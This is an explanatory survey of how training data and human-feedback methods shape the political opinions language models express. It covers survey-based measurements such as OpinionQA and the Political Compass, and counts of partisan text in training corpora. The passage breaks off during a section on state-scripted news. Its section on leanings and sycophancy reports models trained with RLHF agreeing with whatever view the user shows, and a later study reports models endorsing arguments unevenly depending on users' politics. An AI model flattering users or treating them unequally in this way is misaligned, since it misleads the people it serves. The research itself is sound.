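# How Training Data and Human Feedback Shape the Opinions Language Models Express

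## How a language model comes to express opinions

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting how a text continues, one fragment at a time. Chatbots built on such models answer questions on almost any subject, and their answers on disputed subjects often lean to one side. Most of these positions emerge from training, and developers write few of them by hand. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to fit text that people wrote and judgments about which answers are better. These judgments come from people and, increasingly, from other models.

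Training happens in stages, and each stage affects the opinions a model expresses differently. The question "Should immigration be reduced?" can serve as an example for all of them.

### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model works through a huge corpus, predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word), and each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of its weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose makers published every dataset and every intermediate version. Their pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

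The product is a base model, which continues text. It answers a question only when an answer is the likely continuation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. The immigration question could likewise lead into another line of a questionnaire, a newspaper column, or a quarrel in a comment thread. Some of those continuations favor a reduction and some oppose it. So far the model has learned which words tend to follow which, so a change in the lead-in can change the opinion it expresses. This makes base models awkward to poll, and Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, had to add "Response:" after each question to get them to answer.

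Base models have also become less distinct from assistants. After pretraining, the Olmo 3 pipeline adds "midtraining" on a further 100 billion tokens to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in that mix. A recent base model may therefore already have been trained on a fair amount of assistant-style text, so its answers may not be a pure record of what the web contains.

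### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect instructions paired with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. As Lambert explains, the model still predicts the next token, but only the tokens in the answer count toward the error, not those in the user's prompt.

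Through SFT, the model learns to answer the immigration question and to end its reply. It also learns from the example answers what position to take. If the examples on political topics mostly lay out both sides, the model will tend to do the same, and if they mostly endorse whatever the question proposes, it will tend to endorse. Either can happen without anyone intending it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments follow the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million SFT examples, in categories that include everyday chat, mathematics and exact instruction-following. Roughly 300,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. When developers keep the chatbot's replies in such conversations as the answers to imitate, a stance can pass from one model to the next without any person having chosen it. Bhatia and colleagues followed several models through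 post-training and found that SFT sets most of the stances a model ends up with.

### Preference optimization

SFT shows the model one acceptable answer per question, but not which of two acceptable answers people prefer. That information comes from preference data, which records raters' choices between answers.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe an early and influential version of the procedure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers held conversations with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. (In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply.) The researchers let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, which leaves room for different judgments on a topic like immigration. One worker might find a survey of the arguments helpful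 and another might find it evasive, and a worker who wants lower immigration may prefer a reply that agrees with that view.

Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. They modify a language model to output a single number for any answer to a given prompt, then have it score both answers from each recorded comparison. The gap between the two scores determines the predicted probability that the rater chose the higher-scoring answer, from 50% when the scores are equal to close to 100% when the gap is large. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the predicted probability of the choices raters actually made. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

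Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. A high score for "No, immigration should stay where it is" therefore means that raters would tend to pick that answer over the alternatives, whether or not it is right. The standard reward model also gives each answer one score rather than one per rater, so the same score has to represent people who disagree about immigration.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's scores to train the language model. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Most versions include a penalty for moving too far from the model that SFT produced. Algorithms differ in how they judge whether a score is good for a given prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to estimate what score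 to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose eight sampled answers to the immigration question include six balanced ones and two that argue against a reduction. If those two score above the average, they become more likely. If all eight take the same stance, the comparison contains no information about stance, and only differences in wording or tone can drive the update.

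Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the recorded pairs without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. In DPO's ordinary form, the model generates no new answers during training, so it learns only from the answers in the pairs. Because DPO optimizes only the gap between the two answers, Lambert notes, the probability of both can fall as long as the rejected one falls further, and the lost probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data.

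Most of the popular preference datasets for methods like DPO now come from models that judge other models' outputs, rather than from people. Olmo 3 was trained on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer came from a large model and the other from a much smaller model of the same family. The pairs are meant to teach quality, but if the large model is more favorable to immigration than the small one, training will push Olmo 3 in that direction too.

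Many pipelines end with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems. GRPO is also common at this stage. No program can check an answer to "Should immigration be reduced?", so this training can affect the model's stance on such questions only indirectly.

### Stance, value drift and amplification

A stance is the position an answer takes on a disputed question, which can be support, neutral or oppose. Some studies label an answer that favors reducing immigration as "support" for the reduction, while others label it as "oppose" for immigration, so it helps to state what is being supported or opposed. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers usually sample several answers and report how often each stance occurs.

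Value drift, a term from Bhatia and colleagues, is a change in those frequencies between two points in training. If a model answers the immigration question neutrally 40% of the time before SFT and 75% of the time after it, its values have drifted toward neutrality. The term applies whether the change is for better or worse.

Amplification occurs when a model's opinions are more lopsided than its training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) test for this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by training models on survey questions to which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They control the share of training answers that comes from each group. If, for example, 70% of the training answers are Democratic, a model has amplified the imbalance if it sides with the Democrats in 85% of its answers that match either group. A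 model that does so in 70% has copied the imbalance, and one that does so in 60% has reduced it but still leans Democratic. The term does not apply when the training mixture is even, because there is no imbalance to amplify.

### Expressed opinion and belief

All of these terms describe output. Whether a model also *believes* that immigration should fall is a separate and much-disputed question. Research on training doesn't need to settle it, because any influence a model has on users comes through what it writes. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) similarly defines endorsement as an output that presents a proposition as true, with no assumption about intentions behind it.

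Philosophers disagree about how far to attribute mental states to language models. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest attribution, by analogy with animals, whose beliefs and desires need not match human ones exactly. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) starts from another view, that belief consists in stable patterns of outward behavior, regardless of the internal mechanism. This view makes the question partly testable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the other answers well. Weaker models were much less coherent.

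All of those cases have a factual answer, though, and models may not be as coherent on immigration policy. Even on settled facts, a model can be persuaded to change its answer. Sokol and colleagues got some models to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain by first establishing that the model and user were friends who trusted each other. Newer models resisted for longer. It is also unclear whether the belief would belong to the underlying model, one conversation with it, or a persona it adopts. Smolin and Wilder leave that question open, and the term "expressed opinion" does not assume an answer.

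A single answer is weak evidence of a model's opinions, especially on a forced-choice test, where the model must pick one of the listed answers. The same model may give a different answer when it can respond freely.

### Leanings, sycophancy and instructions

A one-sided answer can come from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the view the user has shown, rather than from a fixed leaning. Suppose a chatbot opposes reducing immigration when the user has revealed nothing. If it gives the same answer to someone who introduces herself as a campaigner for tighter borders, that points to a leaning. If it switches sides, the cause is sycophancy. Earlier research that Sokol and colleagues summarize found sycophancy throughout models trained with RLHF, probably because raters had preferred agreeable answers. Sycophancy therefore also comes from training, but its political direction depends on the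 user. When a survey question has slanted wording, a sycophantic model can agree with the slant and appear to have a fixed leaning.

Developers can also instruct a model through a system prompt, which is text placed ahead of the conversation and usually hidden from the user. The prompt might tell the model to take no side on immigration, for example. It doesn't change the model's weights, so removing it removes its effect. Researchers who query a model without the consumer product's system prompt may therefore get different answers than the public does. If a developer builds the same policy into the SFT examples instead, the neutrality becomes a property of the model, and from outside it looks the same as a leaning that nobody planned.

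### Skewed compared with what?

The opinions a language model expresses are skewed if they differ from a reference point, which is usually an even balance between the sides, the distribution of public opinion, or the weight of evidence. Calling a model skewed means little without saying which reference point is meant.

A model's opinions can be judged by whether they are evenly balanced, match public opinion or follow the evidence, and the same model can be judged differently under each standard. In June 2026, Gallup (2026) asked US adults how legal immigration affects job opportunities for workers born in the United States, and 33% saw a negative effect, 27% a positive one and 36% none. Suppose, for illustration, that the best research pointed firmly to no effect. An evenly balanced model would argue harm and benefit equally often. A model that mirrored the public would give each answer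 about as often as the survey respondents did. A model that followed the evidence would answer "no effect" nearly every time. Whichever model a developer builds, critics who apply either of the other two standards can fairly call it skewed.

Each standard has problems. Giving each side equal weight requires counting the sides, and "Should immigration be reduced?" has two or three depending on whether "keep it as it is" counts as a separate position from "increase it". Equal weight also looks perverse when one side is plainly mistaken, as in a dispute over the shape of the Earth.

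Public opinion changes over time and differs between groups. In June 2024, 55% of Americans wanted less immigration. Two years later, Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* reported that 29% did, while 35% wanted to keep the present level and 31% wanted an increase. A model that matched the country in 2024 would have become skewed by 2026, even with no change in its weights. In the 2026 poll, 48% of Republicans wanted a decrease, compared with 19% of Democrats.

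Evidence can help answer the factual parts of a question about immigration, such as its effect on jobs or tax revenue, but it can't settle how much the interests of migrants should count against those of residents. Even on the factual parts, someone still has to judge what the evidence shows.

Public opinion has a practical advantage over both alternatives because polls quantify it. This may be why earlier evaluations, as Bhatia and colleagues observe, typically compared finished models' answers with opinion polls.

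## Opinion surveys put to language models

Pollsters have spent decades writing questions that measure what people think, and researchers can give the same questions to a language model. To compare the model's answers with people's, researchers have to decide what counts as the model's answer and how to measure the distance between the two sets.

### From a poll to a score

Most later studies follow a method from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). Its dataset, OpinionQA, uses 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults whom the Pew Research Center surveys regularly. Pew publishes each person's answers and demographic details, so the researchers could work out how the whole sample and each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65, answered each question.

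The researchers give the model each question in the format of an exam, with lettered options followed by "Answer:". They then read off the probability of each letter as the next token, ignore every other continuation, and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose the question is "How much does legal immigration help the economy?" and the model gives the four letters probabilities of 6%, 42%, 9% and 3%, with the remaining 40% spread over other continuations. After rescaling, the model's "opinion distribution" is 10%, 70%, 15% and 5%. If a question offers "refused" as an option, the researchers analyze that option separately.

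To compare this distribution with the public's, they use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means the share of answers moved, multiplied by the number of steps each moves along the scale. The measure respects the order of the options. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is nearly right and one that answers "not at all" is badly wrong, though a measure that ignored order would treat them alike. The alignment score is then:

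alignment = the average, over all questions, of 1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options, excluding "refused". A score of 1 means the model's and the public's answers have identical distributions, and 0 means their answers are at opposite ends of every scale.

In an invented example, the public splits 20%, 35%, 30% and 15% on the immigration question, and the model's share for "a fair amount" is 35 points higher than the public's. To match the public, 10 of those points must move one step to "a great deal", 15 must move one step to "not too much", and 10 must move two steps to "not at all". The distance is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.45, and the alignment is 1 − 0.45/3 = 0.85. The table adds two other imaginary models.

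| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 20% | 35% | 30% | 15% | | |
| Model in the example | 10% | 70% | 15% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Always picks the public's favorite | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Picks at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The model that always gives the most popular answer scores worst because its answers don't reflect how divided the public is, and the best score goes to the model whose answers don't depend on the question.

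### What OpinionQA found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now several generations old. Every model matched the US public less closely than any of the 60 groups did. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. The models that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback were closest to liberals, well-educated people, and people with high incomes. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so human feedback did not always produce this shift.

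The gaps between groups were small. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.79 with moderates and 0.77 with both the very liberal and the very conservative. The RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with the very conservative. It was therefore closer to liberals than to conservatives, but it matched liberals less well than davinci did. This is because it put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer to most questions, including approval of Joe Biden, while real liberals disagree with each other (see the table's third row). When the researchers compared it with the most common answers of liberals and moderates, instead of the full spread, it matched them well. On religion, however, it was closest to conservatives.

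The table's last row points to a more serious problem, which *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) investigated. The researchers gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. All the models had some bias toward or away from the letter "A", whichever answer it labelled, and the smaller ones often chose it almost regardless of the question. After the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were close to uniformly random.

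A model that answers at random will look most like whichever group's answers are most evenly split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, within their categories, lower-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics give the most evenly split answers to the Pew questions. People over 65 and widowed people, whom OpinionQA had identified as poorly represented, give the least evenly split answers. Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when the option order changed, but this doesn't rule out random answering, which looks the same in any order. OpinionQA's findings about base models therefore probably reflect how evenly the groups are split more than they reflect the training text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the liberal shift in tuned models could be an artifact too, but that is less certain, since later studies that control for option order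 find a similar tilt in newer models.

### Newer models and other countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues also introduced in 2023, draws on Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs in dozens of countries. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reran the comparison on about 2,300 questions and 60 national populations from those surveys, and again found that the models appeared closest to the populations with the most evenly spread answers. Rankings of countries by similarity to a model therefore need the same caution as rankings of American groups.

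More recently, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models: Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as far apart as possible), the models' plain English answers were on average 0.31 to 0.37 away from those of people in the 13 language and country combinations tested. Part of this gap was unavoidable, because the study recorded one answer per question and prompt, and a single answer can't match a divided population. In the invented example above, always choosing the public's most common answer still leaves a gap of 0.27.

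Changing the language of the question changed the answers, but did not reliably bring them closer to the answers of people who speak that language. Telling GPT-5.4 that the user came from a given country narrowed the gap between its answers and those of people there by less than 0.01. Asking it to predict how a person from that country would answer narrowed the gap by 0.07. A model can evidently encode more about a population's opinions than its default answers reflect.

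The lack of spread that OpinionQA found in text-davinci-003 has persisted. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about economics. Each model played a survey participant and answered in free text, and another model sorted the answers into Pew's four options. On average, the base models' distributions were 0.42 to 0.46 steps away from the human ones, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the post-trained models and 0.58 for uniformly random answers. So these base models did better than chance, at least when they could write freely, while two of the three post-trained models did worse. Because the models were playing participants, the result shows how well they can reproduce a range of opinions, not which opinions they give by default.

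Different models also give many of the same answers. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models a forced-choice test of 42 questions about subjects such as human nature, justice and the purpose of life, ten times each. The models agreed on around half of the 119 available positions.

The scoring method can matter as much as the choice of model. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured how far a small Mistral model's average answers were from those of Americans. When the model reasoned before answering and Libovický averaged over many sampled runs, the distance was 0.022, about the size of a typical difference between Western countries. When he took only the most probable response, it was 0.188, more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. He also tested whether the model's answers to different questions were correlated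 in the same way as people's, who for instance tend to hold certain views on religion and on working mothers together. In the set-up that produced the 0.022 distance, the pattern of correlations was unlike that of any of the six countries he examined.

### Political orientation tests

Political orientation tests turn a set of answers into a position on one or more political scales. The most widely used with language models is the Political Compass, an online questionnaire from 2001. Respondents rate 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", by choosing one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give two scores between −10 and 10, one from left to right on economics and the other from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions.

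The reference point here is the test's own center, (0, 0). Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Navigating the digital spectrum* that this point need not be the average of any present-day population. The test's designers do not publish the weights given to each answer, so the researchers recovered them by submitting 372 random answer sheets to the website. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither.

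Early studies using the test mostly placed chatbots in the left-libertarian quadrant. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 of these studies and found that ten had used prompts that made the model choose one of the four answers. They then gave the test to ten models without such an instruction. Five of the models never or almost never chose an option, and even the most compliant chose one only 76% of the time. The researchers read 100 of the replies that did not fit the format and found that 6% were refusals and 63% gave arguments on both sides. They argue that if a model normally lays out both sides, the side it picks under pressure is poor evidence of its political values. When prompts demanded a choice, GPT-3.5 usually complied and GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would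 otherwise lose their job.

Small changes in wording also moved the scores. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your view on the following proposition?", and gave them to GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model. GPT-3.5's score moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) between two versions, further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own map for 2020. Its answers to 23 of the 62 propositions changed between agreement and disagreement depending on the wording. When the researchers asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead, GPT-3.5's answers switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions and Mistral's on 23, with no switches in the other direction for either model.

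The order of the options can distort scores on the Compass, though Röttger and colleagues did not test this. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on economics and +4.36 on the social axis, which is distinctly authoritarian, regardless of what the propositions said. Newer models may be less sensitive to option order. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, reversed the options on its multiple-choice questions and found that scores changed little, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of scores across models.

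*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the test, arguing that models lean in the same direction on many political questionnaires, though it accepts that fixed choices miss much of what a model would write. Röttger and colleagues' own results offer some support, since both of their models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings. The critique most weakens exact coordinates and claims about single issues. Claims about a general lean can still hold if the lean also appears when researchers ask in other ways.

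### Repairs

To address these criticisms, researchers can ask each question in many paraphrases, shuffle the options, and sample repeatedly, then report the range of results along with the average. They can also negate the statement. A model that agrees with both "immigration should be reduced" and "immigration should not be reduced" has shown a tendency to agree rather than a position on immigration. Röttger and colleagues mention an early example in which GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist on a negated version of the Compass. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) summarizes research showing that larger models handle such changes better but still make mistakes, most of all when an edit reverses the meaning. The most thorough remedy is to drop the options and classify what the model writes, as Bhatia and colleagues do.

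Debevc and colleagues combined many of these repairs. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and option order, at three levels of numerical precision. They arranged the option orders so that a model that ignored the propositions and chose answers only by their letter or position would score at the center. The larger models still scored as left-libertarian on average. For the largest Gemma model, about 70% of individual answers were in that direction, compared with 50% expected by chance.

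The smallest Gemma model's answers pointed left-libertarian exactly 50% of the time, so it showed no detectable response to the content. Its score was near the center, and a careless reader could have called it the most balanced of the eight models. Researchers need to check that a model responds to the content before they treat a centrist score as evidence of moderation.

For *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri ran the Political Compass test four times per language on five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, in English, Spanish and French. Fourteen of the 15 combinations of model and language scored as left-libertarian; the exception was GPT-3.5 in French, whose social score was just on the authoritarian side. The exact positions were much less stable. GPT-5.2 scored −5.7 on economics in English and −7.4 in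 French, and four or five of the ten pairs of models switched order when the language changed, though some of those pairs were nearly tied. Rewording the English questionnaire moved four models' economic scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points. On a second political test, some of the differences between languages disappeared and others appeared.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found similar results when models voted on real parliamentary motions. Smaller models sometimes changed their vote when the prompt changed, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. The overall political pattern held under every wording.

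Free-text results remain the hardest to reconcile with the other findings. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, the models' answers moved toward the economic right when they wrote freely. When Debevc and colleagues had Qwen models reason and write an answer before choosing an option, the scores were 1.9 points further left than with direct multiple choice, although only 12 set-ups per model were similar enough to compare. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but they mean that no standard correction can convert a multiple-choice score into a prediction about free text.

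### What a survey score can and cannot show

A carefully repeated survey can show that a model tends to pick answers on one side in a given language and format. For larger models, the direction of that tendency has been largely consistent on broad political tests. Small differences between two models' scores deserve little weight, particularly if the studies used different wording.

A tendency that appears in survey answers may not carry over to what users see. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested this for social traits such as empathy and impulsiveness. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into about 2,300 situations in which a user asks for advice, then compared 25 models' free-form recommendations with their questionnaire answers. The questionnaire answers predicted the recommendations poorly.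 Models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. Where people split evenly between two actions, a typical model recommended the same one more than 90% of the time. The study did not test political questions. Political opinions might carry over better, but a survey alone can't show whether they do.

A survey score also cannot show where in training an opinion came from. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models resembled the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. They declined to conclude that the raters were the cause, since neither the data nor the raters behind OpenAI's commercial models were public. Levy Yeyati and colleagues had the same difficulty explaining the differences they found between languages, which could reflect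 the available text, the users in each market, or how much effort a developer spends on each language. The same score could result from web text, the example answers in SFT, raters' preferences, or partly from the format of the test. Telling these causes apart requires access to the training data or to versions of the same model from different points in training.

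## What the training text contains and what happens when it is changed

Most developers keep their training data secret, but a few publish it, so researchers can measure how much of it is political and which way it leans. These measurements can't establish that the text caused a model's opinions. To test that, researchers have compared models trained on different text, including partisan news, online encyclopedias, news scripts from the Chinese government, and invented endorsements of companies.

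### Counting political documents

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues made one of the widest counts of political content in training data. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three families of open models whose training sets don't overlap. They randomly sampled 200,000 documents from most of the datasets and 500,000 from Dolma 3, the main Olmo 3 corpus. They left out code, mathematics and non-English text. For Olmo 3, they also examined the data from midtraining, SFT and DPO.

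This came to about 1.4 million documents, too many for people to read, so two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their instructions were to consider partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), the positions a document takes, and what it emphasizes or leaves out. If only one model detected a leaning, the document received that label. If they detected opposite leanings, it received Gemma's label.

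| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3 SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3 DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

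Political text is a small part of every dataset, and each dataset has more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. The post-training datasets contain less political text than the pretraining corpora, but that text is much more one-sided. It may also have a disproportionate effect, since Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT sets most of a model's stances.

The classifier's mistakes affect these ratios. Ceron and colleagues tested it on 2,923 American news articles that human annotators had rated. It identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, labeling many of the others neutral. It did better on 145 documents from the Dolma corpus, identifying 89% of the right-leaning ones and 81% of the left-leaning ones. If these misses were the only errors, the true imbalance would be larger than the table suggests. For instance, if the news figures applied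 to Dolma 3, its ratio would be about 2.25 instead of 1.77.

False alarms are harder to assess, because one test set contains only news and the other has no neutral documents. The classifier assigned a leaning to 14% of the news articles that the annotators considered neutral. The rate must be lower on ordinary web pages, because the classifier assigned a leaning to only 6% of Dolma 3. But nearly all of those pages are neutral, so even a low rate can produce many wrong labels. If the rate were 2%, almost a third of the documents labeled as political in Dolma 3 would not be political.

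The researchers checked the direction of the skew by matching web addresses to 94 American news outlets. In the three corpora where this was possible, 80% to 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker support than it seems because they counted 74 of the 94 outlets as left-leaning, so the figure would be 79% even for a corpus that drew equally on every outlet. The check also isn't fully independent of the classifier, because it included only documents that the classifier had labelled as left or right.

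Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also tend to cover different subjects. Both often cover the federal government, climate or China, but minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing come up more on the left, and taxes, Christianity and gun laws more on the right. A model may therefore learn about a given subject mostly from one side, which may not be the side with more documents overall.

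### Comparing the text with the models

For a finer comparison, Ceron and colleagues scored both the text and the models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy, and the score for an issue is:

text stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

Each policy's score is (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it, so scores run from −1 to 1. In The Pile, 459 documents supported restricting migration and 533 opposed it, which gives −0.07, or nearly even. For expanding environmental protection, 1,061 documents were in support and 313 were opposed, which gives +0.54.

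To score the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which match voters with parties. Each model received each statement 2,160 times, in 72 combinations of wording and instructions, some of which negated the statement. They then correlated each model's eight scores with the eight scores for the text in each dataset used to train it.

The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven pairings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It was highest for Olmo 3 after SFT, at 0.96, but Olmo 3's base model had already reached 0.92. The lowest correlation, 0.66 for Pythia, was not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to Pythia's many invalid answers.

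The average correlation of 0.88 rests on little data. Each correlation has only eight points, and the true value for Falcon, measured at 0.88, could plausibly range from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of Olmo 3. The pretraining corpora are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their scores, so Falcon's opinions would probably match Pythia's training text about as well as they match Falcon's own. The correlations show that models and English web text tend to lean the same way on the same issues, but they can't link a model's opinions to its particular training data.

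Even a stronger correlation would not establish the cause, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. Chatbots wrote many of the answers in modern post-training datasets, so a leaning in that data may reflect the opinions of earlier models as well as shape those of later ones. The language models that labelled the documents may also share the leanings of the models being tested. If they labelled some left-leaning text as neutral, that would help explain why the classifier missed more of it.

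### Further training on partisan text

In an early experiment, Feng, Park and colleagues continued pretraining two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six sets of text (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023). Each set was left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning and came from either news outlets or Reddit. The researchers filtered out likely hate speech to avoid creating hateful models, then gave each version the Political Compass test. RoBERTa can't write answers, so it filled in the missing word in "I ___ with this statement".

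Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the clearest case, training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (moderately authoritarian) to −3.03 (moderately libertarian). Most shifts were far smaller. On a 20-point scale, RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news. Its economic score moved by 0.90 and 0.61, respectively. Röttger and colleagues moved GPT-3.5 further than that just by rewording the question, so the smaller shifts may be within the noise of the test.

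Feng and colleagues also tested whether giving RoBERTa more partisan text, and more passes over it, would make the model extreme. Its scores never approached the ends of the scales, and on economics they stayed near the center. The leanings did carry over to other tasks. When the researchers trained the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation, each was stricter with outlets of the opposite leaning.

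Three years later, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on modern chat models in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026). They simulated users with different politics who argued with a model for five turns, and used other language models to judge whether each reply endorsed the user's argument. The four models tested, from the Qwen and Llama families, endorsed left-leaning users' arguments more often than right-leaning users', even when both users defended the same position for different reasons.

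The researchers then trained two Qwen3 models further on 52,304 encyclopedia articles. One version of each model received the Wikipedia text, and the other received the same articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model. After the Wikipedia training, the smaller model still endorsed left-leaning users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-leaning users'. After the Grokipedia training, it endorsed right-leaning users' arguments 1.2 points more often. In the larger model, the gap in favor of left-leaning users was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. The two versions of each model differed only in their training text, so the text must have caused the difference.

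Both encyclopedias mostly frame their subjects from the left, with Grokipedia modestly further to the right, according to earlier research that *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) summarizes. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared biographies of American politicians and found that Republicans' biographies are, on average, further to the right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, while Democrats' are not. A modest difference between two sources was thus enough to erase a clear gap, at least when the model was trained on the text last. But Elbouanani and colleagues measured whose arguments a model endorses, and the positions it takes unprompted might shift less. Because a language model wrote the Grokipedia articles, their experiment also shows that one model's leaning can pass to another through published text.

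### News that a government scripted

Some governments control much of what their citizens publish, and developers train language models on that text. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether this affects models from American companies. Outsiders can't inspect or alter those companies' training data, so the researchers combined evidence from six studies, five of them about China.

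Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus of web pages, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with two sets of articles. The first set was 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government, and the second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The share ranged from 3.3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, and was close to the overall rate among documents about soccer or the weather.

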